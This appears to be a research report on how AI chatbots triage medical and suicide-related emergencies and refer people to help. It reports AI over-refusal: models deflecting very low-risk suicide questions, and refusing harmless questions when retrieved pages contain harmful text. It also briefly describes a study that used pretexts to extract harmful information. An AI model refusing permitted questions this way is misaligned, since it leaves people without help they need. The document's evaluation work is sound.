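Emergency referral is one of HealthBench's seven themes and has 482 conversations. Physicians judged whether each was an emergency, not an emergency, or possibly one depending on facts the user hadn't given. For example, a parent might write only that a child has bumped her head. A good reply could ask whether she has vomited or seems confused, or tell the parent to take her to an emergency department if either happens. This design penalizes both a model that sends everyone to hospital and one that reassures everyone.

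However, adding up points can give a high score to a reply that leaves out a critical referral. Suppose a reply to someone with heart attack symptoms can earn 40 points, including 10 for telling them to call an ambulance. A reply that omits this but does everything else still scores 75%. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends a separate flag for critical safety errors that good scores elsewhere can't cancel. In training, a developer could get the same effect by treating a missing referral as a safety violation in the safe-completions formula, so that *s* and the whole reward fall to 0.

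The points used in training also determine how readily the model refers people. The earlier referral rule applies, where F is the points lost for a needless referral and M is the points earned for a needed one. If both are 10, the model scores highest by referring only when an emergency is more likely than not. For a threshold of 1%, M must be 99 times F. A developer who copies a benchmark's points into training also sets a referral threshold, perhaps without realizing it.

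Some researchers already train models on lists like these. *Health-SCORE* (2026) turns HealthBench's criteria into a shorter set of general ones, starting with those about interpreting health data. *CLR-voyance* (2026) includes emergency referral among its themes, but it trains a model to support decisions about patients who are already in hospital, where such a referral would send them.

### Recent scores

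*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in September on the 453 emergency-referral conversations for which most physicians had agreed on one category. The models only had to choose the category. A model that chose correctly for every conversation would have an overall score, macro-F1, of 1.

| Model | Overall score | "Depends" cases recognized | Non-emergencies sent to emergency care |
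|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 0.81 | 76% | 3 of 134 |
| Jev | 0.79 | 86% | 0 of 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 79% | 1 of 134 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.72 | 70% | 0 of 134 |
| GPT Luna | 0.70 | 62% | 6 of 134 |

Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text, was slightly behind GPT Sol. All five models rarely sent a non-emergency straight to emergency care, but had more trouble with cases that depended on missing facts. The instructions may have contributed, because You and colleagues defined those cases more narrowly than HealthBench does. They also turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. Choosing a category is easier than writing a reply that a frightened person will act on, so these scores don't measure how well the models refer people in conversation.

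A later version, HealthBench Professional, was in use by November 2026. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that this version adjusts scores for reply length. The adjustment matters in both training and testing, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion but is harder to use in an emergency.

### When the person says no

Current models almost always recommend outside help to someone who says plainly that they are suicidal. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) held 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 models in September. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific service. Rewarding these models for giving a crisis line's number in the first reply would therefore change their behavior little.

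The simulated user then declined the help each time the model recommended it, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In each of the five product lines with two versions in the test, the newer version stopped sooner. Severity made surprisingly little difference. Models continued through an average of 4.3 refusals when the user expressed an intention to act and 3.0 when the user had only a passive wish to be dead.

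Models sometimes stopped referring the user to help but still addressed the danger. After the user declined, Claude Opus 5.5 asked about their safety in every reply, and in 76% of its conversations it recommended outside help again after the user had changed the subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral but asked about safety in only 2% of its replies while the user was declining. GPT-5.6 Luna usually repeated the referral and asked about safety.

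Only 173 (2%) of the models' 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked why the person didn't want to call, although programs that train laypeople in suicide prevention teach them to ask this. Someone may have had a bad experience with a crisis line or may be afraid that the police will come. Developers could reward models for asking about the obstacle and then making a referral that addresses it.

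Nepal and colleagues can't tell why newer versions persist less, and nobody has established how persistent an assistant should be. The user in their test gave the same refusals every time, and the researchers accessed the models through the API, without the extra instructions and safeguards a consumer app may have.

Clinicians may not agree on the right reply. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists had low agreement on 360 chatbot replies because they gave different weight to safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context. Shared criteria seem to help. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that clinicians who used the VERA-MH scoring guide for conversations about suicide reached an agreement of 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.70.

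### Deflecting safe questions

Over-refusal means declining or deflecting a request that the assistant could safely have answered. The best-known study of it in conversations about suicide is the 2025 RAND study led by Ryan McBain. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions according to the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The researchers then put each question 100 times to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The versions, which date from late 2024, were ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*

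PsyPost reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini always declined to answer the very high-risk questions directly. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk ones, such as questions about statistics, but Gemini answered only 25% of them. ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. ChatGPT also frequently deflected low-risk requests for help, including one for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. When it referred people to a hotline, it consistently gave an outdated number instead of 988, the current US crisis line. A fixed referral message that staff keep up to date would prevent that mistake.

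In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked newer models and Ash, a mental health chatbot, the same 30 questions. The table shows how often each gave a direct answer.

| Clinicians' risk rating | GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 53% | 36% | 63% | 5% |
| Low | 89–93% | 65% | 55% | 69% | 27% |
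| Medium | 62–69% | 13% | 16% | 19% | 18% |
| High | 34–79% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Very high | 0–14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Flash was closer to the clinicians' ratings than Gemini 1.5 Pro. It directly answered very low-risk questions more often and never directly answered high-risk ones, but it still deflected the very low-risk ones almost half the time. OpenAI's models didn't improve steadily. GPT-5 directly answered 34% of high-risk questions, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. Ash gave the fewest direct answers overall, and Stamatis and colleagues, some of whom work for Ash's maker, present the comparison as favorable to Ash. But 95% of its replies to questions that clinicians considered very low-risk were deflections, which is over-refusal by the clinicians' standard.

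Neither study shows how many people got the help they needed. The clinicians rated how dangerous an answer could be, not how much danger the person asking was in. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* describes a medium-risk question from someone who said they were having suicidal thoughts and wanted advice. That person needs a direct answer and a referral. A question about suicide statistics, rated very low risk, could come from a student or from someone planning suicide.

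Web search can cause over-refusal too. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave models harmless questions with retrieved passages, many of which contained harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B declined 53% of the questions, while Qwen1.5-7B declined 5%. A Llama model declined more often as the amount of harmful text grew, especially for questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law. These are small, old models, so current assistants may do much better. But when a parent asks about a swallowed cleaning product, a search could easily return pages about deliberate poisoning, so developers should test whether such pages cause refusals.

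### Other mental health conditions

In 2026, researchers at Northeastern University tested eight chatbots on 16 conditions and problems, including suicide, eating disorders, substance use, bipolar disorder and postpartum depression. In hundreds of conversations, they tried to get harmful information, either stating a dangerous intention openly or hiding it behind a pretext such as research for a novel. Most of the models resisted these attempts when the subject was suicide or self-harm, but their safeguards failed quickly on most other subjects, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*.

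Claude was the safest overall, and Grok did as well as Claude's Sonnet model. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had a failure rate of 81%. The identical rates are odd, and 13 of 16 is about 81%, so the figure may count conditions rather than conversations. The researchers were trying to defeat the safeguards, so ordinary users would get harmful answers less often.

Annika Schoene, one of the researchers, said of the protections for suicide, "They could do that for substance use, eating disorders or anything else." The companies did not respond to the researchers or to the university's news service. In earlier statements, Anthropic said it had trained Claude to handle emotional distress with care and, where appropriate, connect people with crisis support. Google said it was training Gemini to direct people in an acute mental health situation to real-world help. OpenAI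 wrote in October 2025 that it had made progress but had more to do. All three companies have explicit policies on suicide and self-harm, but those policies don't cover many of the other conditions. We would expect gaps like these if a company trains its models to follow a written policy.

Stamatis and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different set of prompts. All six general-purpose models gave harmful replies more often about eating disorders than about suicide and self-harm. The rates were 54% and 29% for GPT-5.2, and 40% and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Five of the six also did worse on substance use than on self-harm. Ash had much lower rates but the same weakness.

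*Between Help and Harm* (2025) reports that models gave the most harmful or inappropriate replies to messages about self-harm, followed by suicidal thoughts, and did comparatively well on substance use. This seems to contradict the Northeastern researchers' findings, but they tested whether they could extract harmful information from models, while *Between Help and Harm* tested how models respond to people in a crisis. A model can be good at withholding harmful information and still give a poor reply to someone who has just hurt themselves.

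Peart and colleagues tested models on depression, psychosis and domestic abuse without trying to trick them. Three mental health support workers helped write nine scenarios in which a user asks for everyday help, such as a recipe or a message to a friend, and also mentions five worrying details. The support workers also decided what a good reply would do, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside. The researchers either put all five details in one message or spread them across 21 messages.

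GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 26% to 59% of conversations when the details appeared together, but in only 3% to 6% when they were spread out. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were 68% to 97% and 59% to 87%. The details were the same in both versions, so the models had the information they needed. Developers could train on conversations like these, rewarding the model for raising the concern no later than a support worker would have.

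## How well chatbots recognize medical emergencies in tests

Outside researchers can describe an emergency to a chatbot and check whether it sends the person for help, even though they can't see which replies the company rewarded in training. In the best-known test of this kind, ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of emergencies. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues ran the test within days of the product's launch in January 2026 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* that February, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

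### Sixty cases and four choices

The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 medical situations, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included findings such as vital signs and lab results. Three physicians decided how urgently the patient in each of the 60 resulting vignettes (short written cases) needed care. They accepted only one answer for half the vignettes and either of two neighboring answers for the other half.

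The researchers then gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each vignette. The patient was a man or a woman, and Black or white. Some versions included a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms, and some mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. The 60 vignettes produced 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

Every message ended with instructions for ChatGPT Health to give a short explanation, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. The letters stood for monitoring at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency room now. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

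The table shows the results for the vignettes with only one accepted answer.

| Correct answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did best on cases of intermediate urgency and worst on the least and most urgent ones. It over-triaged the mildest cases especially often when the message contained only symptoms, as most messages from home would. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted 61 of 64 responses to these symptom-only messages as too urgent, compared with 22 of 64 when the message also included test results and examination findings.

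In 35 of 160 responses about patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room, the only answer that was too urgent for them. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health sent no patient without an emergency to the emergency room, but this can only be true of the milder cases.

The stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and this gap disappeared when the researchers compared answers to the same vignette. A developer who withheld answers below a confidence threshold would have caught few of the mistakes.

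### What the 52% rests on

The headline figure, 51.6%, is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 concern just two situations.

One is an asthma attack in a 36-year-old who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, the patient's oxygen is low, the carbon dioxide in the blood is high and the lungs are moving much less air than usual, a combination that warns of respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 28 of 32 responses, 13 with the test results and 15 without. It often mentioned the warning signs in its explanations, but then pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

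The other is diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health missed it in 5 of 32 responses, all to messages that included lab results. In explaining those responses, it cited reassuring details such as normal potassium. When the message described only symptoms, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room every time.

A referee for the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues objected that this was a small basis for the main claim. The researchers responded by testing four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction (anaphylaxis), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery (aortic dissection). ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 responses. The researchers ran these tests on January 27, more than two weeks after the first ones, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

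Across all six emergencies, ChatGPT Health missed 33 of 192 cases, or 17%. That rate depends on which emergencies were tested, and would have been 88% with only asthma and 0% with only the textbook cases. Nobody knows how often users ask about each kind of emergency, so the combined rate isn't a better estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in ordinary use.

Running 16 variations of a case doesn't solve this problem. The same referee pointed out that most of the variations barely changed the answers, so ChatGPT Health had not really faced 960 separate tests, and its 64 emergency responses are closer to two independent data points than to 64.

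The asthma result is still worrying. The asthma patient is in danger because of how the attack is likely to progress, even though the symptoms are not yet as alarming as those in the textbook cases. People may be more likely to ask a chatbot about an illness like this than about a stroke, because they aren't yet sure it is an emergency.

### A reassuring remark

Of the four variations, only the remark from family or friends had a statistically significant effect, and only in vignettes for which the physicians accepted two answers. ChatGPT Health's answer differed from its answer to the basic version in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with the remark and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) without it.

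Of these 40 changes, 21 were toward less urgent care, a slim majority that was emphasized in the abstract. The remark seems to have mainly made the answers less stable, rather than consistently less urgent. Only 3 of the 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe.

The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender on under-triage, but there were too few misses to rule out a large one. The results are compatible with odds of under-triage for Black patients from half to seven times those for white patients.

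### A crisis banner that came and went

One vignette described a person with suicidal thoughts who had considered a method. When the message contained only symptoms and history, ChatGPT showed its crisis banner in all 16 runs. When the researchers added normal lab results, which don't make a suicidal person any safer, the banner appeared in none of the 16 runs. ChatGPT Health recommended the same urgency in both versions, so the fault seems to lie in whatever triggers the banner, not in the model's assessment of the case.

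At a peer reviewer's suggestion, the researchers extended this test to seven situations involving suicidal thoughts, using 14 vignettes, which produced 224 responses. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses, all from four of the vignettes.

The alert banner is meant to appear whatever the model writes, but the test results suggest that it was unreliable. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the person had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when they hadn't. One situation produced all 16 banners in the first group, and one produced 23 of the 25 in the second. These counts don't support as clear a pattern as senior author Girish Nadkarni described in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). He said that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk," because they appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone had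 described a method.

### Did the answer format cause the misses?

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold." But Ramaswamy and colleagues thought ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages real people send, because their test vignettes were complete and well organized.

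In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) in Sydney tested how much the format mattered. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directly.

Their first study tested five models on 17 new cases. Accuracy was 63.6% with the original answer format and 70.1% when the models received ordinary patient messages and replied in their own words. The format made a large difference for three of the models on an asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format. When required to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency room 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it all 25 times when they could write freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

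In an early version of the paper, the researchers concluded that the format caused the poor triage and that natural conversation fixed it. But the first study had changed several things at once, and its ketoacidosis patient was much sicker than the original one. In the second study, the researchers therefore gave six models the 60 original vignettes, in one variation each, in four formats. A physician checked the versions rewritten in a patient's words and had eight replaced because the rewriting had changed the content or urgency.

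| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies missed, 4 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original format with a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

On the four vignettes behind the original headline result, the models this time missed more emergencies when they answered a patient's message in their own words (50%) than in the original format (17%). Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim that natural conversation improves triage. They now argue that the format can greatly raise or lower the measured rate.

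That conclusion is well supported, but it doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. In the original format, all six models recommended the emergency room every time for the asthma patient with test results, while ChatGPT Health had missed that emergency in 13 of 16 responses. The study log lists ChatGPT Health's model as a version of GPT-5 mini, so the model's small size may partly explain the misses. However, the Sydney researchers tested only one of the 16 variations, and ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies in that variation.

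Other variations might have led to more errors. In a separate check with the symptom-only emergencies, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in only 7 of 16 variations for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis, and it did so less often when the message included the reassuring remark. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 variations.

The two teams also disagree about the correct answer for the asthma patient. The physician who audited the replies in Sydney did not think someone who can speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses must go to the emergency room immediately. The original physicians relied on asthma guidelines and agreed closely with one another. Their case is strong when the message includes the test results, but weaker for the symptom-only version, which has the same correct answer even though the model can't see the results that clearly show the danger.

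### Why "go now if..." is hard to score

In free text, the models typically answered that the symptom-only ketoacidosis case looked like ketoacidosis. They advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, seek medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them.

Nearly everyone with ketoacidosis who followed this advice would go to the emergency department. Patients with a meter and test strips would probably get high readings and go, and patients without them would go anyway. Yet the advice usually counted as a miss, because the two language models that graded the replies were told to score the main recommendation and ignore what the patient should do if something else happened. They recorded "see someone today" as "within 24 to 48 hours," the closest of the less urgent lettered options. Every free-text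 miss on the four emergencies was of this kind.

The two graders could also disagree widely about the same replies. When six models answered the original wording of this case in free text, one grader counted one reply as sending the patient to the emergency department and the other counted five.

Giving full credit for any mention of the emergency room would be no better, because a chatbot could end every reply with "go to the emergency room if it gets severe" and be scored as never missing an emergency, even if it had told a dying patient to rest. A frightened reader may also stop at "see someone today" and miss the emergency room advice that follows.

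Some conditions are also more useful than others. A patient with a meter can check "if your ketones are high" right away, but a patient told "if you get worse" has to judge how much worse, perhaps alone and at night, when they may be least able to.

Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, give an example of how confusing such a reply can be. Someone wrote that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. ChatGPT-5.5 first told them to sit or lie down and sip water. It then listed about a dozen danger signs that would mean calling 911, followed by several common causes, and asked only at the end whether they could walk steadily. Almost all of this was sensible, but a dizzy person would have to work out which part applied to them.

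A fairer test would let the conversation continue. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of free-text replies made seeking more urgent care depend on a fact the model didn't have, and 37% asked a direct question. They propose scripting the patient's answers in advance and scoring the model's recommendation after it receives them. In the ketoacidosis case, the patient would report a high reading and the model would have to recommend whether to seek care immediately. The test should also record how many messages it took to reach the recommendation.

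### Psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used a similar four-level scale but got nearly the opposite result. Its 112 vignettes covered suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders, confusion and other problems, with equal numbers at each level of urgency. The 15 chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. When the researchers instead defined emergencies as cases that at least three-quarters of clinicians rated as emergencies, the chatbots missed 35 of 430, or 8.1%.

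Of 786 wrong answers, 763 erred toward caution by rating the case as too urgent. The chatbots did worst on patients who needed an assessment within a week, classifying only 19.6% correctly, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Clinicians agreed less about cases in the middle of the scale, so some of these errors may be differences of opinion.

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more. This would happen if they were about equally good at telling urgent cases from mild ones but had different thresholds for recommending urgent care. Further analysis supported this explanation, since all the chatbots ranked the cases in much the same order, and adjusting each one's thresholds afterwards improved its accuracy without causing it to miss more emergencies. The researchers tested the adjustment only on reworded versions of the same cases, so it might work less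 well on new ones.

In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often recognized that a person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe. They still recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because the person wasn't actively suicidal or violent. In their asthma explanations, the chatbots similarly gave more weight to the absence of a familiar danger sign than to the signs that were present. They reported high confidence in all 23 misses.

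The answer format mattered less here than in the Sydney study. The chatbots recognized 94.4% of emergencies on average with the four-level scale and 96.2% when the researchers asked for a one-sentence recommendation instead.

These conditions were favorable, however, because a language model wrote the messages with instructions to include every fact needed for the decision. The typical message was 564 words long, and few people in a psychiatric crisis would write anything so complete. The 5.5% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 15.9%. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant, though they tested models from eight companies and none from Microsoft.

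### Newer models and incomplete messages

CARE-Bench better shows how chatbots respond when people leave things out. Hua and colleagues adapted real medical conversations and questions into 500 cases, in which the patient reveals the facts in one to three steps. At each step, the model receives everything the patient has disclosed so far and writes a reply. The correct reply may be to ask for more information or to recommend home care, an ordinary appointment or urgent care, which here includes same-day care as well as the emergency room.

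The researchers tested 11 models on 269 steps, 51 of which called for urgent care. The table shows some of the results when the models received only the patient's words.

| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases wrongly called urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 3 of 51 | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3 of 51 | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 of 51 | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 of 51 | 10.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 23 of 51 | 2.8% |

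In this selection, the models that missed the fewest urgent cases raised many more false alarms than the one that missed the most. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do reduced GPT-5.5's misses from 8 to 5 but increased Gemini Flash Lite's from 3 to 10.

The models did worst when the right response was to ask for more information. They asked only 19.0% of the time, or 33.5% with the short instruction. When they didn't ask, they usually recommended an ordinary appointment. A person who has been told to book an appointment may never mention the symptom that would have made the case urgent.

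These results have some weaknesses. GPT-5.5 both helped write the cases and graded the replies, and a length limit may have affected 9% of the replies. Gemini Pro's very high miss rate in particular needs to be confirmed in a test that allows longer replies, because a limit would most affect a model that puts its recommendation last.

Another test suggests that models make poor use of facts that come up late in a conversation. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models increasingly long portions of nurse-patient conversations and had them predict the urgency at five points. The models picked out relevant facts from the later parts, but the probability they gave to the correct level tended to fall as the conversation went on. Their predictions clustered around the middle of the scale and matched one another more than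 they matched the correct answers. A test that supplies the complete record at the start would not detect this.

Newer models do better on some narrower tests. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The study separately counted replies with no clear recommendation (2, 3 and 6 of each model's 150 replies), which may leave a patient no better off than a wrong recommendation would.

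None of these results comes close to the 99% sensitivity that OpenAI reports for its latest GPT-5 models, but OpenAI used its own cases. The choice of cases could easily produce such a high figure, since ChatGPT Health scored perfectly on the four textbook emergencies. OpenAI could largely settle whether this happened by publishing its cases and the models' replies.

An overall accuracy figure can mislead in the same way. The six models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (October 2026) were right in 89% of cases, but half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies. A program that always answered "go to the emergency department" would have scored 50% and missed no emergencies, but it would have been wrong almost every time in a test with the same mix of cases as ordinary health questions.

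The error rate depends on which patients are counted, as it does in ambulance dispatch. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, tested a language model on 10,030 real emergency department records, using a five-level hospital scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. The model gave too low a priority to 13.1% of all patients, but to 67.1% of level 1 patients, who may need life-saving treatment immediately.

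Even that number overstates the problem for someone at home. Nearly all of these patients ended up at level 2, which still means they are seriously ill and shouldn't wait. Hospitals need to distinguish the two levels to decide whom to treat first, but a chatbot would tell patients at either level to get emergency care now.

The researchers also tested a version with added rules. It gave the same urgency level every time they repeated a case, but it gave 29.8% of all patients too low a priority and placed 45.1% of the level 1 patients at level 3 or lower. Rules can make a system consistent but wrong, so developers who want a fixed flowchart to make the decision need to test its rules as thoroughly as the model.

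### When real people ask

In all of these tests, researchers or software wrote the patient's messages. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a randomized trial at Oxford with 1,298 British adults. Each participant read a description of a medical situation, chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some talked it over with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

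When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as those using the models at choosing the next step, and significantly better at naming a condition.

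The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full description. One reason was that people left out important facts. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. People then failed to pick out the correct suggestions, partly because only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were right.

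Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, it gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then recommended calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number.

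These models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it is less clear that they would fix the rest. CARE-Bench found that much newer models still seldom ask for missing facts, and a reader can easily pick the wrong one from a long reply full of conditions. The participants were also imagining an illness. Someone really in pain might describe it more accurately than a person working from a written description, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

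Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results poorly predicted which situations real people would find difficult. A good score with simulated patients therefore can't replace a trial with people. The most useful next study would repeat the Oxford trial with current models and ask participants what they would do right after the first reply.

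## What the handover gives the person in danger

Even when an assistant recognizes an emergency and recommends the right service, the person may still have to look up the number, call it and explain everything again to a stranger. Forms of handover differ mainly in how much of this they leave to the person, who may be frightened, ill or alone.

| Form of handover | Who has to act | What can go wrong |
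|---|---|---|
| A line of advice | The person finds a service and contacts it | They don't know whom to contact, or don't try |
| A number or link | The person dials or taps | The number is wrong or belongs to another country |
| A fixed, vetted text | The person reads and follows it | The system misses the question and generates an answer anyway |
| A message to a friend | The friend gets in touch | The person never named a friend |
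| Contact from a professional | Staff call, and the person answers | Nobody picks up, or nobody is on duty |

### Advice and nothing else

A sentence such as "please talk to a professional" never goes out of date, but it leaves the person to find and contact help alone. Evidence from the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website suggests that few people act on such advice. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month take the site's anonymous test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% score above the cutoff for severe thoughts, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline, even though they are already on its website.

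People often don't follow a human counselor's referral either. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 654 callers whom a US crisis line had referred to health care. When researchers phoned them about two weeks later, 41.9% had followed through. The rate was 76.7% for callers already in treatment and 26.1% for the others. Getting an appointment is harder than phoning a free helpline, so more people might follow an assistant's referral to a helpline.

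### A number that works where the person is

In December 2025 the technology site The Verge published Hart's *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, a test of whether chatbots give people a usable crisis line number. Hart, who was in London, told several chatbots that he had been struggling and was having thoughts of hurting himself, and asked directly for a number to call.

| Chatbot | First response |
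|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini | Correct services for the UK |
| Claude, DeepSeek, Character.AI | US lines, in some cases with a few international numbers or a question about location |
| Earkick, Therachat | US numbers only |
| Grok | Refused to engage, but named an international suicide prevention association |
| Meta AI | Refused repeatedly |
| Replika | Ignored the message and chatted about its own name |

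When Hart removed the mention of self-harm, Meta AI gave him numbers for Florida. Meta blamed a technical glitch, and Hart got local resources after the company fixed it. Only one reporter ran the test, with one main prompt, and the products have changed since, so the table is a poor guide to which chatbot is best today.

Anthropic's and Meta's chatbots made errors because they didn't use Hart's location, which they could identify correctly when he asked. Chatbots without access to his location could have asked for it before giving any number. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist who works for a health technology company, told Hart that people in acute distress may not be able to troubleshoot a bad referral and may take it as further proof that their situation is hopeless. She recommended a short list of local services with links to phone, text or chat.

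Other testers found similar faults. Scienceline, a science magazine, reported on a study of 29 chatbots in which 23 suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for another country. The news site Futurism found that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, often gave wrong hotline numbers to a tester who threatened suicide. Numbers can also come late. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, only three of seven chatbots gave a specific number, and two of those gave it two messages later than they could have, without a link to tap.

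A chatbot can show a crisis line's number without relying on the language model to generate it. When Hart first tried the mental health chatbot Ash in October, it gave him only the US line. When he tried again, the generated reply still contained the US line, but the developer had added a pop-up box beside it with the correct UK services and a link.

### Do people use the number?

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) is among the few experiments on this. The trial included 1,580 users of Koko, an app where users post about their troubles and other users reply. A classifier, with human moderators for uncertain cases, had flagged their posts as a possible crisis. Everyone saw a list of crisis services for their country.

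The app asked a randomly chosen half of these users how likely they were to use the services. Only 21.8% answered "very likely." Those who gave another answer could choose a worry from a menu and read a short reply to it. For example, someone afraid that the police would come could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. Several hours later, the app asked users in both halves whether they had tried any of the services.

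| | List only | List plus replies to worries |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 805 | 775 |
| Answered the later question | 327 | 325 |
| Reported using a service | 130 | 159 |
| As a share of those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| As a share of everyone flagged | 16.1% | 20.5% |

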